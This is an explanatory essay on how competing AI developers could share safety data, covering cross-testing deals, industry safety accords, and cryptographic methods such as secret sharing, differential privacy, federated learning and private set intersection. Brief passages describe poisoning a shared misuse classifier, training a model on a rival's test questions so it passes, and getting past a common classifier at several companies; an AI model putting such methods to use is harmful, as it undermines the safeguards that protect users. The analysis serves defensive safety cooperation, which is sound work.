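A more formal version seems to have stalled. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* described talks between the two companies about testing each other's models under a legally binding agreement. The details come from unnamed sources. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through an API (the interface that customers' software uses to send questions to a model). Each would have promised not to retain the other's data.

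Reports disagree about whether the talks were still going on. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a negotiation in progress, but the Chinese summary places the discussions earlier in the year, and The Information's headline is in the past tense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". This is weak evidence because it relies on a podcast's summary of other people's reporting, though it is consistent with the other evidence. Neither company appears to have announced a signing by early December 2026.

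Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests two obstacles. A tester could use the model's answers for distillation, and a written warning from a rival would be damaging evidence in court if the company released its model anyway. The first is not very convincing for this deal, because any paying customer can already collect answers from a commercial model. The second is more serious, and cryptography would not remove it, because a company that learns of a danger through an encrypted protocol still knows about it.

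### A standards body and a White House accord

OpenAI has said publicly that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 15 September 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the cooperation had been under way for several weeks and that collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

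Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Those quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* say the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. Nobody has explained what the new body could do to a member that ignored it.

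李 says in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the body's organisers had also not decided who could join or whether it would test models itself, and that they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The body does not appear to have launched by early December. If it launches, a common definition of an incident could be its most useful product for information sharing, because companies can't sensibly add up figures that each has defined differently.

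Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. Most of the reporting under the accord takes place within each company, and the promise to meet does not oblige any company to tell a competitor what an auditor found.

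After the signatories met government officials on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. It is also to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. In November, at the French government's initiative, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies signed a separate text that includes a promise to disclose known risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

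Contracts with outside evaluators have gone further than any of these. In October Anthropic said it would give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own risk team's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the access excludes users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it linked to the White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation.

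Developers are therefore showing outsiders things they would be unlikely to show each other. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that the companies still set the terms, and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. METR will also be in the unusual position of knowing a good deal about two direct competitors. It could compare them better than either company could alone, but this raises the recursive oversight problem again, since both must trust METR to keep their secrets from each other.

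### What a promise to delete data is worth

The testing deal of 2026 would have relied on each side's promise to delete the other's data. When company A tests company B's model through the API, A's questions go to B's servers and the model's answers come back to A. A could use the answers to train its own model, and B could use the questions to train its next model to pass the test.

A can check very little of this. B could sign a certificate of deletion or let an auditor search its storage. The auditor could prove a breach by finding a copy, but could not prove that no copy exists. A could also wait for B's next model and give it 200 of the old questions and 200 new ones of equal difficulty. If the model gets 90% of the old questions right and 80% of the new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries. But B could explain the gap innocently, because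 A was supposed to report the model's faults and B was supposed to fix them. The test also wouldn't show whether B's engineers had read the questions and learned what A was worried about.

B can't inspect A's computers either, but it is in a better position because every question passes through its own servers. It knows how many answers A has received and can set a limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A test with 20,000 questions would produce about 0.125 per cent as many. If A secretly kept every answer, it would learn something about B's model but probably couldn't copy much of it.

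The promise therefore looks adequate for protecting the answers but weak for protecting the questions. If A can easily write new questions for each round, it can simply assume that B has kept the old ones. If the questions are hard to write or dangerous to reveal, as in a test of weapons knowledge, A needs a technical barrier such as double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test questions.

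Deleting everything also has a safety drawback. If A finds a serious fault and B denies it, A may have destroyed its own proof. The two could avoid this by leaving one encrypted copy of the test record with a neutral party for an agreed period.

### When a contract is enough

A contract deters a breach by making it cost more than it brings in. Let g be what a company would gain from the breach, q the probability that the other side discovers and can prove it, and L the resulting loss, including both damages and the end of future exchanges. A company that cares only about money will keep its word if

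q × L > g

Suppose misusing a shared jailbreak report would bring a company $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. To deter misuse, the loss from being caught has to exceed $5 million, and being cut off from five other developers' reports might well cost that much. Now suppose the secret is the design of an unreleased model, worth $1 billion to a rival, and the chance of discovery is 5%. The loss would have to exceed $20 billion. A contract can't make up for poor detection by naming a huge penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the harm.

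The number of parties affects q. If two companies share a secret and it leaks, the company that supplied it has one obvious suspect. In a group of six, it has five suspects, and the Forum plans to bring in companies that are not members. Giving each recipient a slightly different version can identify the source, but only if the leaked text turns up. Repeated dealings raise L, because a company that cheats loses future information as well as any damages. This deters a company less if it expects to pull decisively ahead and no longer need the others.

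Terms of service are contracts too, and the dispute over distillation shows how they can fail. Anthropic says that the 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 each, which may not look unusual for one customer. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hide who is asking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that had begun by early July. The accusers are American companies and agencies with a stake in the dispute. But if they are right, even a developer that can watch its own traffic may notice a breach only after months. It can then close the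 accounts, but it can't take the answers back, and it has little prospect of collecting damages in China.

Cryptography avoids some of these problems and leaves others for a contract to deal with.

| | Contract | Cryptographic protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What protects the secret | Fear of the consequences of a breach | The other side never receives the secret in readable form |
| What the protection depends on | Detection, and either a court or a wish to keep dealing | Sound software and, for enclaves, a trustworthy chip |
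| If a party supplies false data | The others can claim damages if they find out | The protocol may produce a false answer |
| If the question changes | The parties can talk and amend the terms | Someone has to write and check a new program |
| Use of the answer | The terms can restrict it | Anyone who has learned the answer can use it |

Some safety information is useless unless the recipient can read it. A developer can't repair its model's defences against a jailbreak it has never seen, so the Forum's members have to hand over their jailbreaks and rely on the agreement afterwards. Cryptography is more useful when the recipient needs only a result, such as the number of serious failures across six companies or the names that two companies' lists of fraudulent customers have in common. The companies would still want a contract requiring each to enter true figures and to use the result only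 for safety.

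## Adding up incidents and training shared models without pooling records

Developers can count their combined serious failures using only addition, the least demanding operation for secure multi-party computation (MPC). The cryptography is simple enough to work through by hand. The difficulty is that the total can reveal a lot when only a few companies contribute to it.

### A secret sum, step by step

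Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 serious incidents last quarter and want to learn only the total. They can use additive secret sharing, which means splitting a number into random pieces that add up to it. They add modulo 101, which means that sums wrap round to 0 after 100, so 60 + 50 makes 9. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total.

A picks two pieces at random from 0 to 100, say 37 and 82. These add up to 18 modulo 101, so the third piece must be 87 for all three to add up to A's count of 4. A keeps the 37 and privately sends the 82 to B and the 87 to C. B and C split their own counts in the same way.

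| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 37 | 82 | 87 | 4 |
| B's count | 60 | 15 | 35 | 9 |
| C's count | 91 | 44 | 69 | 2 |
| Subtotal | 87 | 40 | 90 | 15 |

Each developer adds up the column of pieces it holds and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 217, which is 15 modulo 101, so everyone learns that there were 15 incidents.

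B learns nothing about A's count from the 82 it received, because A was equally likely to pick 82 as one of the pieces whatever the count was. A faster computer wouldn't help B, because there is no encryption to break.

### What the protocol assumes

This version works only if all three developers follow the instructions, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Cryptographers call this semi-honest security. If C announced 95 instead of 90, the total would come out as 20 and nobody would notice.

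Any two of the three can recover the other's count by colluding. B and C, for example, together hold two of A's three pieces. They can work out the third from A's announced subtotal of 87, because they know they contributed 60 and 91 to it, which leaves 37.

Dropouts can also spoil the sum or reveal a developer's count. If C's connection fails before it announces its subtotal, A and B are left with 87 + 40, or 26, which is meaningless. If they start again without C, each can learn the other's count by subtracting its own from the total. If C leaves after a completed round and the others repeat the sum, comparing the new total of 13 with the earlier one shows that C had two incidents. The developers should therefore agree on a minimum number of participants and a rule against repeating a sum over the same period with a smaller group.

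Another method, Shamir secret sharing, copes better with dropouts. A draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at its secret number, 4, and gives it a random slope, say 30. It then hands out the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 34, 64 and 94. One height is useless because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two fix the line and reveal the 4. The holders can add heights from different secrets just as they added pieces, and if one holder disappears, the other two can still finish the sum. However, any two can also read the secret whenever they like, so lowering the number of heights needed to recover it lets the method tolerate more dropouts but makes collusion easier.

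### What the total gives away

With three developers, B and C can add their own incident counts, 9 and 2, and subtract them from the total of 15 to find that A had 4. Better protection against collusion would not prevent this, because they need only the total and their own counts. They could do the same if a perfectly trustworthy accountant had added up the figures.

Even without an accomplice, B can subtract its own 9 incidents from the total and learn that A and C had 6 between them. If the total had been 9, B would have known that neither had any. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026), a review, describes protocols for banks that remain secure even against coalitions of malicious participants. Such protocols can protect the messages participants exchange, but no protocol can stop a coalition from subtracting its members' counts from the total.

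In a group of a hundred, 99 members would have to collude to work out the last member's figure. Among six frontier developers, five would be enough, or fewer if some companies have published their incidents or had to disclose them in a lawsuit.

Publishing several totals is riskier than publishing one, because answers to several counting questions can be combined to reveal individual records (Vadhan, 2017). Suppose the developers publish one incident total for all models and another for models whose weights anyone can download. If only one developer releases such models, the second total is that developer's own count.

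### Adding noise

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answer. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. Changing one contribution can raise or lower the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. In the coin-tossing survey described earlier, this factor was three, so epsilon was about 1.1.

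For a total, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has its peak at zero and falls away steeply on both sides. The formula for its scale is

scale = (the most that one contribution can change the total) / ε

The amount of noise needed depends on what counts as one contribution. If the developers want to hide whether a particular incident happened, one contribution is one incident, and adding or removing it changes the total by 1. At ε = 1, the noise scale is then 1. The published total is off by 1 on average and within 3 of the true total about 95% of the time, so the developers might publish 14 or 17 instead of 15, which would still be useful.

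But it hides very little about a company. The permitted factor multiplies with each incident, so for nine incidents it is e⁹, or about 8,100. A reader could still learn a great deal from the published figure about whether B had nine incidents or none.

To hide B's whole count, the developers first need to cap each company's count. If they record anything above 20 as 20, one company can change the total by up to 20, so the noise needs a scale of 20. The average error is then larger than the true total of 15. The published figure would be within 5 of the truth only about 22% of the time, and it would be negative about 24% of the time.

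The noise doesn't have to grow with the number of contributors, which is why the method suits a census. If 400 companies average five incidents each, the total is 2,000, and an average error of 20 is only 1% of it. With six developers, the total would be 30, and the same error would be two thirds of it. Repeated totals need more noise. To keep ε at 1 across four quarterly totals, the developers could give each total an ε of 0.25, which raises the noise scale to 80.

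They would also have to generate the noise inside the protocol, from random numbers that they all contribute, because a company that knew the noise could subtract it.

### Which totals are worth computing

With only a handful of frontier developers, noise strong enough to hide one company's count also makes the total useless. They can still compute an exact total if each accepts that its rivals could guess its count fairly accurately. A contract can forbid the developers to pool their counts, but in a group of three it can't stop B from subtracting its own count from the total to get the combined count of A and C.

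Exact totals make most sense when the total itself matters. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed that financial institutions use secret sharing to total their risks, so that the public could see danger building up across the system without seeing any firm's positions. An AI developer might likewise act if it learned that failures of a certain kind had risen from 3 to 30 across the industry, regardless of which companies had them. An exact average of six companies' safety spending would be much less useful to it, and would mainly help each company guess what its rivals spend.

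As with limits on computing, a yes-or-no answer usually reveals less than a figure. But if a company had 19 incidents and hears that the total was no more than 20, it learns that the other companies had at most one between them.

The other option is to find more contributors. Hundreds of businesses use AI models in their products, and they see failures that the developers may not. If 400 of them contributed counts, the noise needed to hide each business's count would hardly affect the total. The total would have to cover all developers' models together, because a separate figure for each developer would expose what the developers want to hide.

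### Sugar beet in Denmark

In January 2008 Danish farmers used MPC to trade contracts for growing sugar beet in a national auction. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who describe the auction in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, knew of no earlier large-scale practical use of MPC. Cuts in European Union support had made it urgent to move contracts to the farms where growing beet paid best, and an auction was the obvious way. But a bid shows how productive a farm is, and farmers didn't want Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor, to know that when it next negotiated with them. Danisco administered the contracts, so running the auction without the company was not acceptable either.

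Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system therefore acted together as auctioneer. Each farmer entered how much he would buy or sell at up to 4,000 possible prices. His computer split these figures into shares and encrypted them for the three parties. The parties added up supply and demand at each price without seeing any bid, then searched for the price at which the two met. Each comparison of supply with demand ruled out half of the remaining prices, so about 12 comparisons were enough.

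The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, reports that the computation took about 30 minutes and that the Danes used the system again in later years.

The system used Shamir's method, and any two of the three parties together could have read the bids. This was tolerable because Danisco and the growers were on opposite sides of the market. The system had no protection against deliberately malformed bids, because its designers thought farmers had every reason to want the auction to work.

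The designers thought MPC also spared the parties an argument they would have had with an ordinary auctioneer, over who could see the bids and who would be responsible if the bids leaked. Rival AI developers would face the same argument over a shared incident database. The evidence that MPC costs less is weaker. The parties had rejected a consultancy as much more expensive, but Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a research team did the work for free.

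In 2011 the members of an Estonian trade association for computing and telecoms companies twice used MPC to compare figures such as profits and labour costs. Talviste reports that the board then decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. Three companies had hosted the three servers, but for lack of resources one person administered all of them and could have reconstructed the original figures.

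### Pay in Boston

Employers in the Boston area have used a similar system since a pilot in June 2015. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which campaigns for equal pay, wanted payroll data that companies were unwilling to hand over. Software from Boston University splits each employer's figures into pieces and masks them with random numbers, so the council sees only the combined result. The university's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* reports that 110 employers had joined by March 2016.

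An early round covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that a later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce. In 2023 the council announced a 30% decline in the gap. Employers join voluntarily and the group changes between rounds, so some of that decline could reflect who took part. The Massachusetts government has since adopted the technology, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes companies using it to comply with a state law on pay data.

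Boston had two advantages over AI developers. It had more than a hundred employers, so subtraction revealed little about any one of them. It also measured averages across a very large number of people, so the result stayed meaningful even if a few employers made mistakes.

### Cyber losses at MIT

The closest precedent for an AI incident register is SCRAM, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to total companies' losses from cyberattacks. Companies encrypt their figures, and a central server adds them up with homomorphic encryption. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that decrypting anything requires a key from every participant. Each company can therefore veto what the others learn, but any one company can also block the result by withdrawing.

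In 2020 MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reported results from seven large companies and 50 incidents. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: failures to stop malicious software, to block unauthorised ports (the channels through which computers communicate), and to manage the logs that record what happens on a system. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports. The combined figures suggested that this standard defence often failed in practice, whereas a single company could have dismissed its own losses as bad luck. AI developers could similarly learn whether safeguards that they all have often fail.

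*Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) puts the number of companies in that first run at six. Bad data may explain the difference, since *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) notes that one company had formatted its figures wrongly. It also describes SCRAM as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add, and that required people to enter data by hand on computers cut off from any network. Many other companies were interested in joining but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

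Reynolds and colleagues later ran SCRAM with 25 companies from one industry, with combined revenues of more than $23 billion. The companies rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported every incident since January 2021 that had cost more than $5,000. In two and a half years they had only four such incidents, at three companies, with total losses of $580,000. The average loss was $145,000 per incident, and the rate was 0.064 incidents per company per year.

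The system also published how many losses fell into each of several bands. One company had lost between $5,000 and $50,000, and two had lost between $50,000 and $500,000. The researchers needed a figure for the largest loss, so they subtracted the likely size of the others from the total and estimated it at $450,000. A rival could use the same method to estimate another company's loss. If the company with the largest loss really had lost $450,000, it could work out that the other company in its band had lost between $80,000 and $125,000. It wouldn't know which company that was, though it might find out from industry gossip.

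The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts a company's losses from the strength of its defences. Under this curve, a poorly defended company could expect to lose more than five times the average each year. But the curve is fitted to three points, and the researchers placed two of them largely by judgement. Because there were so few incidents, the companies got only a rough answer despite giving up some privacy.

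Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, treats the published totals as a set of equations and shows that solving them can reveal sensitive facts about individual companies. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two others. One turns each number into a series of yes-or-no questions and randomises the answers, rather like the coin-tossing survey. The other groups similar values together and publishes only a summary of each group. Both give up some accuracy. The alternative is a larger group. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents SCRAM results from 84 American municipalities, but there are fewer than 84 frontier AI developers.

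### Training a model by repeated addition

Federated learning uses the same kind of sum repeatedly. Suppose three developers want to train a classifier, a program that sorts messages into harmful and harmless. The classifier contains many adjustable numbers called weights. One weight, for a particular phrase, is currently 0.50. Each developer runs the classifier on its own data and calculates how this weight should change to reduce the classifier's mistakes. The three proposed changes are +0.06, −0.01 and +0.04.

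The developers put these changes through a secure sum and learn only that they add up to 0.09. Dividing by three gives 0.03, so the weight becomes 0.53. They do this for every weight in the classifier, then each runs the new version on its own data and they repeat the process, perhaps hundreds of times. In practice they would first scale the decimals up to whole numbers, and might give more influence to a developer with more data.

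Without the secure sum, whoever collects the updates sees each one separately. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues cite attacks that have reconstructed private data from updates or determined whether a given record was in the training data. In a simple classifier, for example, the weight for a phrase changes only if the phrase appears in the data, so an update that changes the weight for a rare chemical shows that somebody has been asking that developer's model about it. The risk is greatest when a model has many weights and is trained on few records, and it grows with every round.

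The secure sum hides the separate updates, but in a small group, the other developers can still work out one developer's update, as before. The second and third developers made changes of −0.01 and +0.04, which add up to 0.03. If they subtract this from the total of 0.09, they get the first developer's change of 0.06. They could repeat this for every weight in every round.

Adding noise would help, but Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues warn that an accurate model generally requires a large epsilon, which leaves it unclear how much privacy remains. They prefer to keep the updates encrypted throughout and, if necessary, to encrypt the finished model too, so that participants receive only its predictions. Five of the seven authors work for Tune Insight, whose platform the paper presents. This encryption prevents participants from inspecting one another's updates, but anyone who can query the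 finished model enough times may still learn something about its training data.

### Drug companies that trained together

Ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, tried federated learning in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of about €18 million. They trained models to predict how small molecules would behave in laboratory tests. Together they had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, and such data are among a drug company's most closely guarded.

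The companies shared only the part of the model that learned general ways of describing a molecule. Each company added a private part that used those descriptions to predict the results of its own tests, so the companies didn't have to run the same tests or tell one another which tests they ran.

The partners reported that all ten companies ended up with better models than they could have trained alone. The gains were small, averaging a few percent, but were larger for predictions about safety and about how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less. A gain of a few percent may still be valuable to a company that chooses among millions of molecules, and much of the budget went to building a system that others could learn from.

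A successor, the AI Structural Biology consortium, began similar work in 2025 using software from the company Apheris. Its members include AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, and Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined later that year. They are using unpublished data to improve OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drugs attach to them. This second collaboration between competitors suggests that they found the approach useful, although the new consortium has mostly different members and a different task.

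Like AI developers, drug companies are few, rich and secretive. But whether a molecule blocks a protein doesn't depend on which company runs the test, whereas two AI developers may disagree about whether the same conversation was misuse.

### An AI incident register

An AI incident register could start with one quarterly total for each of three or four kinds of serious failure. Each developer could then compare its own count with the rest. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe the same use for malicious software, where an organisation that sees a threat growing everywhere can strengthen its defences before its own numbers rise. Developers could also total how often each common safeguard had failed, as SCRAM did, but a long list of safeguards would leave few incidents in each total and make them easier to trace.

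The developers would need to choose who holds the shares. Six developers could hold the shares themselves, or they could follow the Danish example and appoint three organisations with different interests, such as a developer, a government institute and an insurer. Each holder should run its own server with its own staff, or one administrator could gain access to everything, as happened in Estonia.

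Differences in how developers define an incident are likely to cause more trouble than the cryptography. Suppose that seven of B's nine incidents were near misses, which A and C left out of their counts. Without near misses the total is 8, but the protocol still gives 15. In an ordinary survey, an analyst would notice that B's entries looked different and ask about them. Reynolds and colleagues point out that researchers using SCRAM can't clean the data in the usual way, because they never see individual entries.

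Developers can deal with much of this before they start. They could write 30 fictional incident reports, have each company classify them separately, and compare the answers openly. If one company counts 12 as serious and another counts 25, the definition needs work. They should also agree on which company counts a failure that involves two companies' models. If both report it, the total will be too high, and finding the duplicate means matching individual records. Stopping a company from deliberately understating its count requires other methods.

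### A shared misuse classifier

Developers could use federated learning to train a classifier that recognises misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Someone banned by one company can move to another, and each company sees only part of what such people do. A classifier trained on all the companies' data might catch methods that some of them have never seen.

But the updates could reveal what each developer can detect and what its customers asked. With only a few participants, the developers should limit the number of training rounds and leave names and other rare details out of the training data. They could also follow MELLODDY and share a general part of the classifier, while each company keeps a private part that applies its own rules. Companies that disagree about what counts as misuse could then still share a way of representing suspicious messages.

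A participant could also poison the classifier by sending updates that teach it to ignore a certain phrase. These updates might come from a dishonest company, or from an honest one whose data a criminal had seeded with misleading conversations. The secure sum makes poisoning harder to catch because it hides each developer's update. In the earlier example, if the third developer sent −3.00 instead of +0.04, the weight would fall from 0.50 to about −0.48, and the others would see that something was badly wrong but not which update had caused it. The developers can agree to limit each change to, say, 0.10 in either direction, but they then need a way to check that a hidden number is within the limit. Even with that check, an attacker could still shift the weight by making small changes in the same direction over many rounds.

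Each developer should therefore test every new version on examples it has not shared, and be free to go on using the old one. It should also keep its own defences. If all the developers relied on the same classifier, anyone who found a way past it at one could use the same method at the others.

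## Finding matches between private lists and documents

Industry-wide totals can show that attacks are rising, but two developers have to compare individual entries to learn that the same person is attacking both of them. These entries might be the internet addresses that attacks came from, the harmful prompts they blocked or the vulnerabilities they found. A testing organisation might also want to know whether its secret questions have leaked into a developer's training data. Both sides can use the entries that match, and neither needs to see the rest of the other's list.

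### Why hashing a list doesn't hide it

The obvious method is for each developer to hash its entries and send the resulting codes to the other. Identical entries give identical codes, so the developers can see which entries match, and nobody can run a good hash function backwards.

But nobody has to, because guessing works here as it did with the football prediction. Suppose A's list consists of IPv4 addresses, a common kind of internet address. There are only about 4.3 billion (2³²) of them, so B can hash them all. A laptop can compute ten million hashes a second and would finish in about seven minutes. Email addresses are harder to list completely, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers already has many of the likely ones.

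The long random number that protects a commitment doesn't help here. Matching entries get the same code only if both developers attach the same number, so B knows the number and can attach it to each of its 4.3 billion guesses.

Long, unpredictable entries are safer because nobody can guess a 300-word prompt word for word. But anyone who comes across the prompt later can hash it and find out whether it was on A's list.

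### Private set intersection with small numbers

Private set intersection (PSI) solves this by masking every entry with two secret keys, one held by each developer. A well-known version borrows its mathematics from Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method published in 1976 that lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public line. If h is an entry that a hash function has turned into a number, and a and b are the two keys, then

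(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

so the order in which the developers apply their keys makes no difference.

Suppose A has three addresses, which hash to 5, 12 and 30, and B has two, which hash to 12 and 47. A's key is 3 and B's key is 7. They work modulo 101, as in the secret sum.

1. A raises each of its numbers to the power 3 and sends B the results. For example, 5³ is 125, which is 24 modulo 101.
2. B raises each of its numbers to the power 7 and sends A the results.
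3. B raises the numbers it received from A to the power 7 and returns them in the same order.
4. A raises the numbers it received from B to the power 3 and compares the two lists.

| Owner | Hashed entry | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| A | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| A | 30 | 33 | 96 |
| B | 12 | 38 | 29 |
| B | 47 | 64 | 49 |

The number 29 appears on both lists and is second among A's entries, so A knows that its second address is also on B's list. If B should learn this too, A sends back 29 and 49 in order.

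A can't find out B's other address, because to test a guess against the 64 it received, A would have to raise the guess to the power of B's key, which it doesn't know. With numbers this small, A could try every key, so real systems use numbers of more than 70 digits. Without the hashing at the start, A could also look for patterns in the masked numbers. For example, if B's list contained 3, 4 and 12, the masked versions of 3 and 4 would multiply to give the masked version of 12.

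### Counting the matches or adding up values

If B shuffles A's numbers before returning them in step 3, A learns that there is one match but not which of its addresses matched. This is enough for two developers who only want to know whether they have many attackers in common.

Google uses an extension of this method to measure advertising. An advertising company knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought the product and what they paid. They want to know how many people did both and how much they spent in total. The shop encrypts each amount with homomorphic encryption that allows addition, and attaches it to the customer's masked identity. The advertising company finds the matches, adds up their encrypted amounts and returns the encrypted total for the shop to decrypt. Google released the code in 2019 under the name Private Join and Compute. Its engineers chose the Diffie-Hellman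 method because it sends little data, which made it cheaper to run than some methods that need less calculation.

Two AI developers could use the same protocol to learn that they had banned 60 of the same accounts and that these accounts had sent one of them 9,000 harmful requests.

However, the party that supplies the values can choose them so that the total reveals which entries matched. If B gives its entries the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on instead of the true numbers of requests, a total of 13 can only be 8 + 4 + 1, so B learns which three entries matched. A sees the number of matches before it returns the total and can refuse if there are too few, but the trick works with any number of matches. Google's version assumes that both sides follow the instructions, which is easier to expect of a shop and its advertiser than of two rivals.

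### Probing with invented entries

The overlap reveals information about the parties even when both submit honest lists. If A learns that B has logged the same attacker, A also learns that B was targeted and detected the attack. A missing match can be just as informative, since it may mean that B was attacked and didn't notice. Each party also learns the length of the other's list, unless they pad their lists with random entries.

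A dishonest party can learn much more. If B entered all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the overlap would be A's entire list. PSI still lets B guess, but B has to send every guess through A, which must mask it with its own key and can count how many arrive. A would notice 4.3 billion entries, which would take up about 137 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, but not 50 guesses added to a list of 2,000. B could use those 50 to check, for example, whether A has discovered flaws that B found in A's product.

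The simplest remedy is to limit how many entries each side may submit and how often. Another is to use an existing version of PSI in which an entry can match only if an agreed authority has signed it. This would suit vulnerabilities that companies have already reported to a government agency, because the agency could sign each report. It would suit attackers' addresses less well, because usually only the victim sees the attack. The developers could instead agree that either side may ask to see the original logs for a random sample of the matches. This would expose little, because both sides already know those entries. A party that had invented an entry would also have to forge a log.

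### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have the same problem. They need to check that a customer isn't ordering part of a dangerous virus, but the order may be a trade secret, and a full list of the sequences they look for would help people evade the check. SecureDNA, a free system launched in late 2022, compares orders with a list of hazards while keeping both secret.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), who built the system, explain the method in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Software at the DNA company cuts each order into overlapping pieces, some as short as 30 letters of genetic code. By comparison, one commercial tool listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security screens sequences of 50 letters or more. Short pieces make it harder to sneak a virus through in fragments, but they are also easier to guess, so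 plain hashes would not protect them.

SecureDNA uses the mathematics of PSI but adds a third party. The DNA company hashes a piece of the DNA sequence, masks the hash with a temporary random key and sends it to a group of key servers. The servers apply their own secret key and return the result without seeing the piece. The company then removes its mask, which leaves a code it could not have computed alone. It sends this code to a database of hazards encoded the same way, and the database reports any match.

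SecureDNA uses Shamir's method to split a key among its servers, because anyone who held the whole key could work out the orders and the hazard list by guessing. In the designers' example, any three of five servers can process a piece, but the shares held by two reveal nothing about the key. The servers also count requests to limit how fast anyone can probe the list. An order with no matches reveals to the database only its length and possibly that it shares some pieces with another order. A match reveals which hazard entries were involved.

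Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs (letters) of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have rejected 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. A typical check was faster than loading most web pages. The team estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years. These are the designers' own figures, but they suggest that speed and computing costs need not prevent rivals from matching lists of a few million entries.

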